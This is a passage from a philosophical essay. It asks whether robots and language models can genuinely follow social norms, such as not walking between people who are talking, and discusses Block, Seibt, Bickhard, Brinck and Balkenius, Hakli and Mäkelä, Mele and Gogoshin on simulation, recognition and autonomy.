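The same method works for a robot. Block argues that an intelligent being could have senses that register only a finite number of differences, so an hour of its experience could take only a finite number of forms. In principle, programmers could list a considerate response to each one. The robot would then go round the two talkers, apologise when it misjudged the situation and object when somebody else cut through. Its behaviour would fit all five requirements, and predictions from the social stance would keep coming true, even though the robot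 only looked up entries in a table.

One reply is that no such machine could exist. Block considers an estimate that an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences. If each is chosen from 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences, there are (10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>100</sup> = 10<sup>1500</sup> possible strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what intelligence is. The reply does show that real machines which behave this well must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. But then good behaviour matters as evidence of what happens inside, which is closer to Block's position than to Dennett's.

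Another reply is that the programmers' beliefs, not the machine's, explain what it does. Block gives the example of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones's games are brilliant, but only because the grandmasters are. Likewise, the robot with the table goes round the talkers because a programmer once imagined that scene and thought about what would be polite. An interpretationist who asks for the best explanation, as List does, can therefore deny that the robot is considerate. This seems to be the best reply, but it means that predictability can't be the whole test, since the robot is as predictable from the social stance as a person is. The interpretationist also has to take some account of how the behaviour came about.

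Interpretationists could also accept that the machine has beliefs but deny that it is intelligent, since Block's argument was about intelligence. This position is consistent, but it requires so little for belief that having beliefs about a norm would no longer suggest much understanding of it.

But Block's argument does not support premise 3. He rejects the principle that a machine's intelligence is always its designers'. If engineers gave a machine the means to learn and solve problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own even though our parents helped produce it. He also says it would be crude chauvinism to deny that Martians were intelligent merely because they processed information differently from us. His lookup-table example rules out only one kind of inner process, not programming or training in general.

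There is good evidence that trained networks can do more than look things up. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a language model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or describing the board. A second program could use the model's internal activity to classify each square as black, white or empty, with an error rate of only 1.7 per cent. Every game of Othello starts with one of four moves. In one experiment, the researchers excluded all games starting with a particular one of these moves from the training data. The model played those games as well as the others, even though a table of the training games would have had no entries for them.

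### What language models want

Interpretationists have recently applied their view to language models. *AI Wellbeing* discusses a simulated character, powered by a language model, whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The character had many conversations during the day, and the party gradually took shape. Without the goal, little would connect the conversations or explain why the party came about. A norm could likewise connect and explain a robot's actions, if the robot's detours, apologies and complaints made little sense separately but fitted together as the conduct of someone who thought it rude to interrupt.

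Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend up to a point the view that language models only transmit what people have written, as a library does. Even a new sentence can inherit its meaning from older human text. But a model can also invent a name for something new and use it to refer to that thing, and such a name has no earlier use from which to inherit its reference. A natural explanation is that the model intends to refer to the thing. This is possible under interpretationism, according to which a system can have beliefs and intentions without any particular internal correlates, and without intelligence or consciousness.

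Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defend what they call "objective interpretationism". In a comment on the Substack blog pauldfr, Goldstein compares beliefs with tectonic plates. He says that plates exist if and only if they belong to the best theory of geology, and that nobody calls them "as if" objects. In the same way, a chatbot has beliefs and desires if and only if they belong to the best theory of its behaviour, even if nothing inside it has the structure of a belief. The blog's author replies that geologists infer plates as real causes, so plates seem to be more than useful posits. The objection is fair, because geologists can also drill into a plate, whereas Goldstein does not require anything in the chatbot to correspond to a single belief.

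Looking inside a model might not settle whether it is a social agent either. Researchers can search for an internal state that plays the role of a belief, a desire or an intention and classify it accordingly. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* calls this the "Common-Sense Methodology" and argues that it faces problems even in standard cases. If a state counts as a belief because of what it leads the system to do, researchers have to study behaviour as well.

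It is also unclear what would have the beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) accepts that the intentional stance is often useful for language models, but warns that it can be much harder to apply to them than to people or animals. Changing the context easily alters what a model appears to believe, and models readily treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Goldstein replies that we should not look for one set of beliefs in the whole model, because each conversation has its own agent.

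In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers also ties the agent to a conversation, but he calls it a "quasi-agent" with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". The prefix sets aside whether these are real beliefs. Like the instrumental social stance, this lets researchers study the behaviour without deciding whether premise 3 is true, whereas Goldstein and Lederman's view contradicts that premise.

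If the agent lasts only as long as the conversation, it can follow only some norms. It can take turns and apologise for misreading a question, but it can't keep a promise to do better next week unless the next conversation includes a record of that promise.

Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about whether the behaviour has to be explained by beliefs and desires. They cite a study of the Ultimatum Game, in which a proposer suggests how to split some money and a responder either accepts or leaves both with nothing. An early version of ChatGPT offered more as the proposer if it had previously played the responder. Agents that write software provide stronger evidence. They divide a task into steps, run tests and revise their plans when something fails, and it is natural to describe this by saying what they are trying to do and what they think the code contains.

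Goldstein and Levinstein raise three doubts about these agents: users set their goals, they start each session with no memory of the last, and their training gives them a patchwork of tendencies that depend heavily on the prompt. The doubt about goals is weak, since an employee whose manager sets her goals still has them. Engineers can deal with the lack of memory by storing records between sessions. The patchwork is more serious, because it threatens the explanations interpretationists rely on. Suppose the robot goes round the two talkers when a colleague says "Please go to the exit" but drives between them when she says "Go to the exit, please". Neither a belief about the talkers nor a norm about interrupting them would explain the difference, so an interpretationist would have to explain it by the wording of the request.

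## Degrees of social interaction between simulation and the real thing

According to the interacting automaton objection, the robot either follows the norm against walking between people who are talking or only simulates sociality. Seibt, in *Robophilosophy*, rejects this choice and treats sociality as a matter of degree. An interaction can also be asymmetric, with one partner having a social capacity that the other only simulates. On this view, a person can greet the robot without pretending, even though the robot is simulating.

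Seibt still accepts much of the objection. In a lecture included in Bielefeld University's *How social should AI be?* (2024), she says that robots can operate in accordance with norms but cannot follow them. She could therefore grant all four premises. She complains that people use the word "simulated" for very different things.

### Five ways to simulate a process

Seibt defines simulation as a similarity between two processes. Her chapter in the volume edited by Hakli and Seibt distinguishes five kinds, from the coarsest similarity to the finest: approximating, displaying, mimicking, imitating and functionally replicating. A robot that fully realises a process isn't simulating it.

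The definitions in the chapter are formal, but an everyday example brings out the differences. When a woman steps aside to let a man pass, she notices him, works out where he is heading, moves out of his way and checks that he has enough room. In informal terms, a robot could simulate this as follows:

| Way of simulating | What the robot reproduces | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approximating | Some parts of the process, and only roughly | It jerks a little to one side whenever anything comes near |
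| Displaying | Enough for an onlooker to recognise the process | It leans over like someone making room, but stays where it is |
| Mimicking | The outward course of the process | It rolls smoothly aside when a hidden operator presses a button |
| Imitating | The outward course and some of the steps behind it | It detects the man and moves out of his path, but never checks that he has enough room |
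| Functionally replicating | Every part that does a job in the process | It notices, predicts, moves and checks, with cameras and motors in place of eyes and muscles |

The robot with a fixed penalty for passing between two people who are talking mimics consideration at best. It takes the path a considerate person would take, but the process that produces the path doesn't resemble that person's reasons. A robot that watches how people in the building walk and adjusts its route when they frown comes closer to imitating, because it does something similar to finding out what people expect. Under the objection, both robots count as simulations, although they would behave very differently in an office where everyone walked between people who were talking.

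### A greeting with three components

Most social actions have several parts, and a robot may be good at some of them and bad at others. Suppose a greeting consists of recognising somebody, smiling and saying hello. A robot can fully realise each part or simulate it in one of the five ways, which gives six possibilities per part. The number of possible profiles for one party is then

6 × 6 × 6 = 216.

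In general, an action with n parts has 6<sup>n</sup> profiles. Seibt calls the full list the "simulatory expansion" of the action.

In her lecture, Seibt compares how two robots greet people, and stresses that her ratings are only for the sake of argument. Kismet, an early robot head that made facial expressions, recognises people poorly, so it only displays recognition. Its smile is worse still and only approximates a human one. Its voice is good, so it mimics the "hello". The humanoid robot Sophia is better at recognising people but has a worse voice. If Sophia imitated recognition, mimicked the smile and approximated the "hello", its greeting would have another of the 216 profiles, so it would not be the same action as Kismet's.

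The other party also has 216 profiles, so there are 216 × 216 = 46,656 combinations. Humans don't always realise every part either. For example, a receptionist who warmly greets a visitor she has forgotten is only displaying recognition.

The robot fully realises every part in only one of the 216 profiles. It simulates every part in 125 of them (5 × 5 × 5). The other 90 are mixed, and calling them either real or simulated would be misleading.

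Vestergaard, Damholdt and Seibt (2022), in *Reconfiguring RD&D processes*, think that some robots have mixed profiles. They distinguish ten levels of sociality, from biological mechanisms of coordination to conscious planning by people who recognise each other and act as "we". For example, people in a lift spread out to give everyone as much space as possible, mostly without thinking. Etiquette is at a higher level, and working out what somebody else believes is higher still. Vestergaard and colleagues say that a robot may realise the preconscious coordination in a greeting, although it can only simulate speaking intentionally. *Depiction as possible phase in the dynamics of sociomorphing* (2023) likewise holds that robots can realise some basic social actions.

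According to Vestergaard and colleagues, robots are generally worse at simulating higher levels of social interaction. Seibt said in her lecture that this no longer quite holds. Language models are an exception, since they can discuss plans and intentions fluently but can't keep a polite distance because they have no bodies.

Seibt also thinks that robots realise simple kinds of social navigation. If so, the robot's detour might be both a real case of keeping one's distance and a simulated case of good manners. A critic can reply that keeping one's distance is not enough to count as social, since drones flying side by side do it too. The classification can't settle this, because Seibt designed it to accommodate both strict and relaxed accounts of sociality. A follower of Tomasello could require the highest level, while someone impressed by animals' social abilities could accept a much lower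 one. The classification would only help them identify exactly which components they disagree about.

Part of the framework seems to favour the objection. Vestergaard and colleagues describe an interaction between two people from at least seven perspectives. Each person has a view of what she is doing, how it will look to her partner, and what an imagined onlooker would take the two of them to be doing. An actual observer adds the seventh. But when one partner is a robot, its three perspectives are the roboticist's, translated into the robot's design. This fits the critic's claim that an automaton has no point of view of its own.

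It is also doubtful whether following a norm comes in degrees. In her chapter in Hakli and Seibt's volume, Seibt says that commitments are "bivalent", meaning that somebody either undertakes one or doesn't. A robot that pronounces the words of a promise more clearly is therefore no more committed. If following a norm is similar, a more precise profile describes what the robot does better but doesn't bring it closer to following the norm.

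### Sociomorphing

Researchers usually explain people's social behaviour towards robots as "anthropomorphism", the projection of human capacities onto something that lacks them. Vestergaard and colleagues developed one questionnaire about the capacities people ascribe to robots and another about the general tendency to anthropomorphise. They came to doubt the usual explanation because some participants showed little sign of this tendency but still went through the motions of a social interaction with the robot. In interviews, participants described adjusting to the robot during the interaction. One was unsure how much the robot expected them to say.

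Seibt and her colleagues call this "sociomorphing". Zebrowski and McGraw (2022), in *Carving Up Participation*, explain it as the direct perception of real social capacities, including non-human ones. They repeat an example from Seibt's group in which people treat a dog as company but, unlike with a human onlooker, can undress in front of it without feeling ashamed. Zebrowski's own dog steals things and brings them into view to get chased. The angrier Zebrowski gets, the more the dog seems to enjoy it. Zebrowski can respond to the dog's real ability to start a chase and keep it going without deciding whether the dog has intentions like a person's.

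Sociomorphing also differs from building a robot to seem human. *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) uses "anthropomorphism" for what the perceiver does and "anthropomimesis" for the designer's work of giving a robot human-like features. A robot without such features can still be easy to deal with, for example if it shines a light on the floor to show where it is about to drive, which people don't do. Bisconti, who draws on the idea of sociomorphing, criticises the assumption that a robot becomes more social the more its interactions resemble human ones.

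If people perceive real social capacities in robots, then robots have such capacities, and the objection faces a serious problem. But the questionnaires and interviews show only that people can treat a robot socially without scoring high for anthropomorphism. In their conclusion, Vestergaard and colleagues describe sociomorphing more cautiously, as perceiving something as a non-human social partner or treating it as one in practice. Treating something as a partner doesn't guarantee that it is one. One of their participants also wondered, "Will it think about it if I don't greet it", which sounds like attributing to the robot the human capacity to mind being ignored.

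Seibt accepts that people can overestimate what a robot can do. Suppose the robot slows down as it approaches two colleagues, Amira and Jonas, who are talking. They think it is waiting for them and make room. They perceived a real capacity if the robot had detected them and was adjusting to them, but they were mistaken if a loose carpet tile slowed it down. Their experience may be exactly the same in either case, so somebody has to examine the robot to find out why it slowed down.

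### Whether a good enough simulation is the real thing

Mark Bickhard compares sociality with a computer program to ask whether a robot that functionally replicates every part of a greeting still lacks anything. A computer that simulates the running of a program actually runs it. For example, somebody who plays an old video game on a laptop that simulates the original console is really playing the game. If sociality is like a program in this respect, a sufficiently good simulation of sociality is sociality.

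A program is a pattern of steps, so anything that goes through those steps runs the program. A rainstorm also requires water, which is why Searle's simulated rainstorm is not a real one. Bickhard holds that sociality, too, requires more than a pattern of behaviour, because the participants must have a stake in the world. He bases this on an account of how anything can go right or wrong for a system at all.

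One of Bickhard's examples is a candle flame. A stone stays much as it is if nothing disturbs it, whereas a flame lasts only as long as it has wax and air. The flame helps to maintain these conditions, since its heat melts the wax and draws in fresh air. But it can only burn, and it goes out when the wax runs out. A bacterium can change its activity as its circumstances change. It keeps swimming while the sugar around it becomes more concentrated, and if the concentration falls, it tumbles and sets off in a new direction. It thus maintains its ability to maintain itself, which Bickhard calls "recursive self-maintenance".

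On this account, a process has a function for a system if it helps to keep the system going. Swimming helps the bacterium only if there is food ahead, so swimming presupposes that there is. This presupposition can be false, as when a bacterium swims towards saccharin, which resembles sugar but doesn't nourish it. This is an error by a standard that comes from the bacterium's own need to survive. Bickhard builds on this in his account of representation, in which an organism represents its surroundings by anticipating what it can do in them, and may be wrong about what it can do.

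Teleosemantics also uses functions to explain error, but it bases them on a system's history. Bickhard bases them on what a process contributes to the system now, and he thinks an account of representation must also explain how a system can discover its own errors. A frog has no access to the history of its species, but it can be affected when something it anticipated doesn't happen. None of this requires consciousness, so Bickhard doesn't object to present robots on the grounds that they lack experience.

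Social norms become relevant when several such agents have to coordinate. Two pedestrians walking towards each other may each keep to the right, sharing an understanding of the situation. Bickhard calls this a "situation convention". It can arise without any reasoning or agreement beforehand. Some conventions must arise this way, because people could not have negotiated the conventions of their first language without already having a language. Larger social realities, such as friendships and governments, also rest on shared understandings.

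Amira and Jonas share an understanding that they are having a conversation, and a colleague who walks round them shares it too. If she misjudges the situation and interrupts them, all three have some interest in putting things right, because she wants to stay on good terms with them and they want to finish their conversation. A robot can make the same apology she would, but on Bickhard's view it has no interest in the outcome, because a system with no stake in its own existence can't have a stake in its existence as a social agent.

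Recharging keeps a robot working, but the robot doesn't need it to stay in existence. A robot with an empty battery stops and can start again a year later, whereas an organism that stops maintaining itself falls apart. So although many robots drive back to a charging station when they run low, which looks a little like the bacterium's search for sugar, this doesn't show that a robot has a stake in its battery.

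Bickhard gives two reasons why the difference between real and simulated sociality matters. One is ethical and concerns how people and robots should treat each other. The other is that we need to know what sociality is to see where a simulation might fall short. He expects simulations to fall short especially in how social life develops over time. Friends, for example, change each other and invent habits that neither had before. A robot that simulates existing forms of friendship might have nothing to drive it to create new ones.

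Critics of Bickhard can test this prediction. If robots with no stake in anything kept developing new conventions with people for years, having a stake would seem less important to how sociality develops. Bickhard could still say that nothing mattered to the robots, but he could no longer cite a gap in their behavior as evidence.

Zebrowski and McGraw discuss a proposal by Ezequiel Di Paolo that might give a robot a stake without making it an organism. Di Paolo suggests that a way of life made up of habits, rather than a metabolism, might be enough for things to have meaning for an artefact. Practising a habit helps to sustain it, and the habit may fade if something prevents it. A robot whose route past the coffee machine lasted only as long as people there responded to it would have something to lose. But it isn't clear that losing a habit would be bad for the robot. Giving up smoking is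 good for a smoker, because there is more to the smoker than the habit. Di Paolo's supporters need to explain how a collection of habits could add up to something for which things can go well or badly.

Bickhard's reason for calling present robots' sociality simulated therefore differs from premise 3. He calls it simulated because of how the robots are organised, regardless of how they came to behave as they do.

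### Recognition between unequal partners

Brinck and Balkenius (2018), in *Mutual Recognition in Human-Robot Interaction*, ask much less of a social partner. In the tradition that goes back to Hegel and includes Brandom, recognising people means treating them as responsible for their commitments. Brinck and Balkenius think this demands too much of robots, and they offer a "deflationary" account based on bodily attention and response. Recognition has three stages:

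- **Identification.** Each partner forms expectations about the other, from movements, gaze and voice, or from earlier meetings and the other's role.
- **Confirmation.** Each partner shows that this has happened. A greeting can do this, but so can a slight change of direction. One can also say a quick "Hello" to somebody who hasn't reacted.
- **Turn-taking.** The partners influence each other's behaviour and keep adjusting who leads and who follows.

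The robot could go through these stages with Amira. It sees that she is talking to Jonas but facing the robot, so it expects her to notice it. It slows down and turns its camera towards her, and she glances back. It waits if she raises a hand and goes ahead if she steps aside and nods.

Robots often produce social behaviour without recognising the other person. Brinck and Balkenius mention robots that keep taking turns without registering that the person hasn't responded. A robot may also greet people because it is scripted to, but the greeting serves no joint purpose unless it is part of an attempt to establish contact. As of 2018, Brinck and Balkenius knew of no robot that fully met their requirements, though they thought all the necessary behaviour was within reach.

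Brinck and Balkenius also discuss a team of engineers who reported that, until recently, their robots had treated people as obstacles. The team gave the robots sensors and software for detecting people and respecting their personal space. Brinck and Balkenius think it would be simpler for the robot to use people as sources of information. It would look for signs of where someone is going and whether they have seen it, then choose its path. The robot can learn more about where it may drive from Amira's raised hand than from a map of forbidden zones.

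On this account, the partners need to be equals only for a particular task and setting. A robot that fetches things may have to coordinate its gaze with a person's, and a robot that jogs with someone has to keep pace. Neither robot has to be the person's moral equal. Brinck and Balkenius even regard features that the task doesn't require as undesirable, for ethical, economic and other reasons.

Interaction involves norms in three ways. First, the task determines which ways of interacting are adequate. A jogging robot, for example, can run too fast. Second, users find some behaviour disrespectful, and designers have to prevent it. Third, Brinck and Balkenius think that responding to one another is normative in itself. Partners react to what has just happened and also prepare the next step, and if one of them keeps looking away when the other seeks eye contact, something has gone wrong between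 them. Researchers can measure the timing of the turns, but Brinck and Balkenius say that this description leaves out what keeps the exchange going.

The norms of the task do little to answer the objection, because designers set them and even a lift can fail at its task by stopping between floors. The demand for respect applies to the designers. Only the norms of responding to one another could make the robot more than an automaton, but the account faces a dilemma about what responding is. If responding to somebody is more than behaving in certain ways at the right times, producing the behaviour doesn't show that robots can respond. If it is no more than that, a critic will say that the robot only conforms to the norms of face-to-face interaction.

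Brinck and Balkenius could reply that the missing element lies between the partners, not inside the robot, where the critic is looking for it. They say that two partners who recognise each other become one system, so that neither can be understood alone. An experiment by Auvray and colleagues, which Zebrowski and McGraw describe, gives this idea some support. Two people who could not see or hear each other moved along a line on a computer and felt a touch whenever they met the other person, a fixed object or a lure that shadowed the other person's movements. They had to click when they thought they had met the other person. When they did meet, both felt the touch and turned back, so they kept meeting. This helped them find each other more often than not.

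The participants' success depended on what they did together. But the pattern requires very little of each participant, and a robot programmed to turn back whenever it touched something could probably take part. The experiment therefore suggests that an interaction can have properties that neither partner has alone, but not that both partners understand a norm.

The objection concerns what the robot understands, but Brinck and Balkenius mostly ask what it has to do for people to work with it as a partner. They expect recognition to change people's attitudes, so that someone who used to predict what the robot would do comes to feel that it ought to respond in certain ways. This change is in the person and could happen regardless of what the robot understood.

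Their account is still relevant to premise 1, that following a norm requires understanding it. They hold that norms don't always depend on giving reasons in words, and much human politeness is quick and physical, such as glancing at someone and stepping aside. If this responsiveness is all the understanding Amira's colleague has when she walks round a conversation, a robot that waits for a raised hand might have it too. But Bicchieri's conditions also require beliefs about what other people expect, and the robot could respond perfectly to Amira's hand without such beliefs.

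## Whether a programmed agent can have norms of its own

So far, "of one's own" in premises 2 and 3 has mostly meant that a state is about something whether or not anybody interprets it that way. People also use the phrase differently, as when a woman says she lives by her own principles and not her parents'. The robot might have a state that is really about the two people talking, and a real aversion to interrupting them, yet the aversion might still seem to belong to the engineers who put it there. If premise 3 is about this kind of ownership, it is a claim about autonomy.

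### Two kinds of autonomy

Engineers call a robot autonomous if it can perceive its surroundings, learn from experience and act without an operator. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä contrast this with the philosophical sense, in which an autonomous agent governs itself. On a definition they take from Gerald Dworkin, such an agent can reflect critically on its desires and either identify with them or change them in light of its higher values. A self-driving car is autonomous only in the engineers' sense, because it can choose its lane but not the purpose of its driving.

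Hakli and Mäkelä illustrate the philosophical sense with the story of a soldier's son who takes on his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years he grows uneasy, goes through an identity crisis, gives up nearly everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. The story is plausible for a human being, but Hakli and Mäkelä doubt that we can even imagine it about a robot.

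### The argument from manipulation

Many arguments against robot responsibility claim that robots lack some capacity, such as consciousness or the ability to suffer. Roboticists can reply that they will build it into the next generation of robots. Hakli and Mäkelä avoid this reply by granting, for the sake of argument, that engineers can build all the capacities that moral agency requires. They argue that a robot with all of them might still not be responsible for what it does, because of how it acquired them.

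They rely on a case by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Her equally talented colleague Beth has decided, after years of reflection, that other things matter more. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When persuasion fails, he hires brainwashers who secretly erase Beth's values and install Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it, and fully approves of her new life when she reflects on it. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although their minds are now alike in every relevant way. If he is right, autonomy depends partly on an agent's history.

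Hakli and Mäkelä think that programming a robot is more like brainwashing than like the way people normally acquire their values. Mele calls a value "practically unsheddable" if an agent's psychology prevents her from bringing about conditions in which she could get rid of it or greatly weaken it. If she did not make it unsheddable herself, he considers the value compelled and not authentically hers. He extends this to a being whom a devil creates with unsheddable values, even though the being had no earlier values for the devil to override.

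Hakli and Mäkelä argue that a robot that learns is no exception, because it needs an objective before it can learn anything, such as a reward function that scores its results. Suppose the engineers reward the robot for crossing rooms without interrupting anybody. It may discover that two people on a bench can be having a conversation, but it didn't choose the goal of avoiding interruptions and can't decide to drop it. In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa accepts that AI systems can identify and pursue goals, but similarly argues that these systems depend on human goals built into their design and so can't be morally responsible. Hakli and Mäkelä restate their argument in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), where they also ask whether people and robots could together form a responsible agent.

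### What people cannot shed

The obvious objection is that people don't choose their genes or their upbringing either. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that someone can be determined from outside and still be autonomous, depending on the kind of determination. The mercenary got his values from his father, but he could later give them up.

This is a good reply about values such as love of war, but it is less convincing about more basic motives. Most people can't stop wanting to avoid pain or caring about their children, and a baby wants comfort long before it has any control over its mental life. Hakli and Mäkelä can't answer that evolution is not a manipulator, because they say that compulsion need not come from an agent. They therefore have to allow that somebody can be autonomous despite having some unsheddable motives, presumably because she can still revise the values she builds on them. But then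 a fixed objective doesn't by itself rule out autonomy in a robot, which would depend on how much the robot could revise.

The reward function is also a doubtful example of a value. It is part of the training procedure, and if engineers switch it off after training, the network will still steer around people who are talking. If the robot values anything, its values must lie in the dispositions it acquired in training. It may be unable to shed those either, but we can't infer that from the need for an objective during training.

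### Education and manipulation

Some philosophers deny that history matters. Harry Frankfurt held that if a person wholeheartedly endorses a desire, and it fits well with the rest of her psychology, she is responsible for acting on it however she came to have it. On this view Beth is responsible for her new way of life, and a robot could be responsible too.

Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, tries to make this hard to accept with the case of an exceptionally kind woman who worked for years to become so. Manipulators give her the values of a ruthless killer overnight, and she acts on them the next morning. It seems wrong to blame her. Mele concludes that an agent is not responsible for an action if four things are true:

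1. For years, until the manipulators intervened, her values kept her from even wanting to do such a thing.
2. She was responsible for having those values.
3. Recent manipulation, to which she did not consent and for which she isn't responsible, suddenly and radically changed her values so that the action attracted her.
4. As a result, she either cannot bring herself to do anything else, or could do so only because of other implanted values that are radically unlike her old ones.

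A new robot doesn't meet these conditions, since it had no earlier values for anyone to erase. Mele's condition for responsibility is negative. It rules out agents with a certain kind of past, and a new robot has hardly any past. To exclude the robot, a critic needs a positive condition, one that requires the right kind of past. John Fischer and Mark Ravizza propose one. They think people become responsible by coming to see themselves, on the basis of evidence, as agents whose choices affect the world and as fair targets for attitudes such as resentment.

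Mele offers no positive condition because of imaginary beings such as Athena, who magically comes into existence with a full set of beliefs and values and the ability to shed any of them. If Athena is possible, Mele thinks, her values could be her own from the start. He is undecided about "minutelings", cloned bodies that receive a copy of some normal person's psychology and live for one minute. Hakli and Mäkelä write that a robot isn't responsible precisely because others engineered its character, but the Athena example suggests that the problem is being unable to shed ready-made values, rather than starting out with them.

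Ordinary children are a closer comparison. Mele imagines Mickey, a kind little boy who is not yet old enough to be responsible for anything. Manipulators replace his values with a rascal's while he sleeps, and the next day he gleefully does something unkind. Michael McKenna thinks that a child's first values are a matter of luck, so it makes no difference how Mickey got his. Mele disagrees because Mickey had already learned from the consequences of his actions and changed some of his behaviour. This gave him modest control over his values, which the manipulators bypassed. The case suggests that education differs from manipulation by working largely through what the learner does and notices, even when he is too young to judge what he is learning.

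### Which of them training resembles

*Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) explains that a model trained only to predict text tends to mirror the values in that text. Developers can then use reinforcement learning to guide it towards values more or less of their choosing. Often nobody states these values, but developers can write them down in a list called a constitution and train the model to follow it.

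The first stage is more like the creation of a minuteling, or the part of infancy when a child picks things up without being able to question them. It differs from what happened to Beth because the model has no values to lose. Feedback training looks more like Mickey's education, since the results of what the model does affect what it does later. But Mickey changed his behaviour because he noticed how people reacted, whereas a training algorithm adjusts the model's connections directly, whether or not anything in the model registers that somebody disapproved. In that respect it is closer to the brainwashers' work.

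*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (October 2026) reports an experiment in which such training gave models beliefs about themselves without giving reasons for them. The models learned the beliefs from reactions that expressed them. Even when tested in other roles, they chose the trained belief from among equally positive or negative ones more often than chance in all 30 combinations of model and setting. The beliefs also affected behaviour. Most models were 12.5 to 15.3 percentage points less likely to state a need of their own when trained to believe that they were worthless than when trained to believe that they were worthy. However, the training did not make models more willing to comply with harmful requests, which they refused at least 94 per cent of the time in every condition.

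Nobody gave these models evidence that they were worthless, but children raised with contempt also come to believe they are worthless without evidence. We call this a bad upbringing, and the children may later overcome the belief. The comparison with brainwashing is strongest if the model cannot reconsider the belief afterwards, but the belief's persistence across roles does not show that it cannot.

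Developers sometimes want a model to value methods of influence that they do not use in training it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), which proposes aligning models from the start of training, includes among its values the principle that people should be influenced only by legitimate means such as evidence and well-reasoned argument. Training a model by other means needn't be hypocritical, because nobody can argue with a model that has not yet learned a language. The principle is harder to set aside if developers still change the model's values by adjusting its connections once it can follow an argument.

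Late retraining is therefore the most suspicious case. Suppose the robot has spent five years in an office, learning from people's frowns where it may go, and an overnight update makes it drive straight between Amira and Jonas. If its earlier habits were values, the update is much like what happened to Mickey.

### Responsible enough

Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, thinks that philosophers ask too much of robots because they overestimate what responsibility requires of people. P. F. Strawson argued that to be responsible is to be a fitting target of practices such as blame, resentment and gratitude. Gogoshin concludes that these practices respond mostly to behaviour, since we can't observe each other's reasons and seldom ask why somebody behaved well.

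For example, a man promises to help a friend move house but stays at a sports bar to watch the end of a match. His friend finds out and resents it. The resentment gives the man a reason not to do it again, but breaking the promise would have been wrong even if his friend had never found out. Gogoshin concludes that praise and blame train conduct directly and can improve people's grasp of moral reasons only indirectly. In this way "we are programming one another". Some people come to act for moral reasons, which Gogoshin calls moral autonomy, but this takes more than praise and blame.

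If the practices require only the capacity to follow moral rules reliably, a robot with that capacity is responsible enough to belong to the moral community, even though it is programmed. Gogoshin cites Susan Wolf's point that a person incapable of cruelty still deserves praise for her kindness.

Blaming such a robot may nevertheless seem pointless, because it can't feel guilty and its victims may get no satisfaction from its apology. People might also use it as a scapegoat for its makers. Gogoshin takes these worries seriously but points out that some people, such as those struggling with addiction or mental disorder, can't always give the response we want either. For both groups, Gogoshin proposes "alternative accountability structures", institutions that would help make amends when the wrongdoer can't. Engineers could also design robots to learn from reproach, so that blaming them would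 at least change what they did next.

Gogoshin accepts that, on this account, adults who constantly break moral rules lack the capacity to keep them and so are not responsible. This is awkward because these are often the people others blame most. It seems more natural to say that a habitual bully could behave better and doesn't. If so, responsibility depends on more than a reliable record of keeping moral rules.

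Gogoshin's conclusion is also compatible with the interacting automaton objection, because a robot whose behavior reliably matched moral rules could join this community without following any of them.

### Values from a robot's own body

Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016), in *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, want to give robots more than a reliable record. They reject lists of rules like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, because a robot would need to understand the rules and their consequences perfectly to apply them. They propose that a robot should learn right and wrong from its own experience, starting from values that arise in its body. For this it needs seven competences:

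1. Internal values based on its "physiology", which consists of essential variables that it has to regulate and simulated hormones.
2. Development through interaction with people and surroundings, somewhat as a child develops.
3. Social emotions such as shame and pride.
4. Learning from what happens to others as well as to itself.
5. Perception of causes, so that it can tell who is responsible for what.
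6. Knowledge of what its actions lead to, so that it can choose an action for the sake of its outcome.
7. An understanding of other agents' goals, so that it can tell helping from hindering.

Their main example is a robot that sees one agent hit another, who cries out. The robot recognises the pain, sees who caused it, responds with something like anger or compassion, and reproaches the attacker or gets in the way.

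The emotions have a simple mathematical form. Each emotional state has four components, and its overall value is

V = hope − fear + relief − frustration.

After an event, the value of the robot's new state is the value of what happened minus the value of what it expected. Suppose it drives between Amira and Jonas expecting a friendly greeting, worth 2, and gets a frown, worth −3. Its new state is worth −3 − 2 = −5, and it becomes less likely to take that path again. If it had expected the frown and nobody had reacted, its new state would have been worth 0 − (−3) = 3, which is relief. On this account, shame is the expectation of social punishment, and pride is the expectation of praise. The robot can learn in the same way by watching a colleague cut through and get frowned at.

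Balkenius and colleagues say that such robots would be true moral agents within the limits of their experience, but admit that they would find some norms difficult. For example, a community may consider it terrible to raise a flag upside down, even though this hurts nobody and the offence depends on what the flag symbolises. The robots have no language in which people could explain this to them. They would also learn the faults of the people they learn from, along with the virtues.

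The flag is a more serious problem for social norms than for morality in general. Walking between two people who are talking does little harm, and its rudeness depends on how people regard it. The robot could learn that doing so leads to frowns, and even feel something like shame beforehand, but it might still lack the normative expectations that Bicchieri requires.

The proposal doesn't answer Hakli and Mäkelä either. Engineers decide which variables the robot has to regulate and what its hormones do, and the robot can't shed these any more than it could shed a reward function. The proposal does change how the values are connected with the rest of the robot. Its dislike of interrupting people would come from its own encounters, and could differ from that of an identical robot in another office. If people can be autonomous despite drives that evolution gave them, this may be the most that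 anyone can ask of a robot's starting point. However, simulated hormones do not give the robot the stake in its own survival that Bickhard requires.

### Understanding without autonomy

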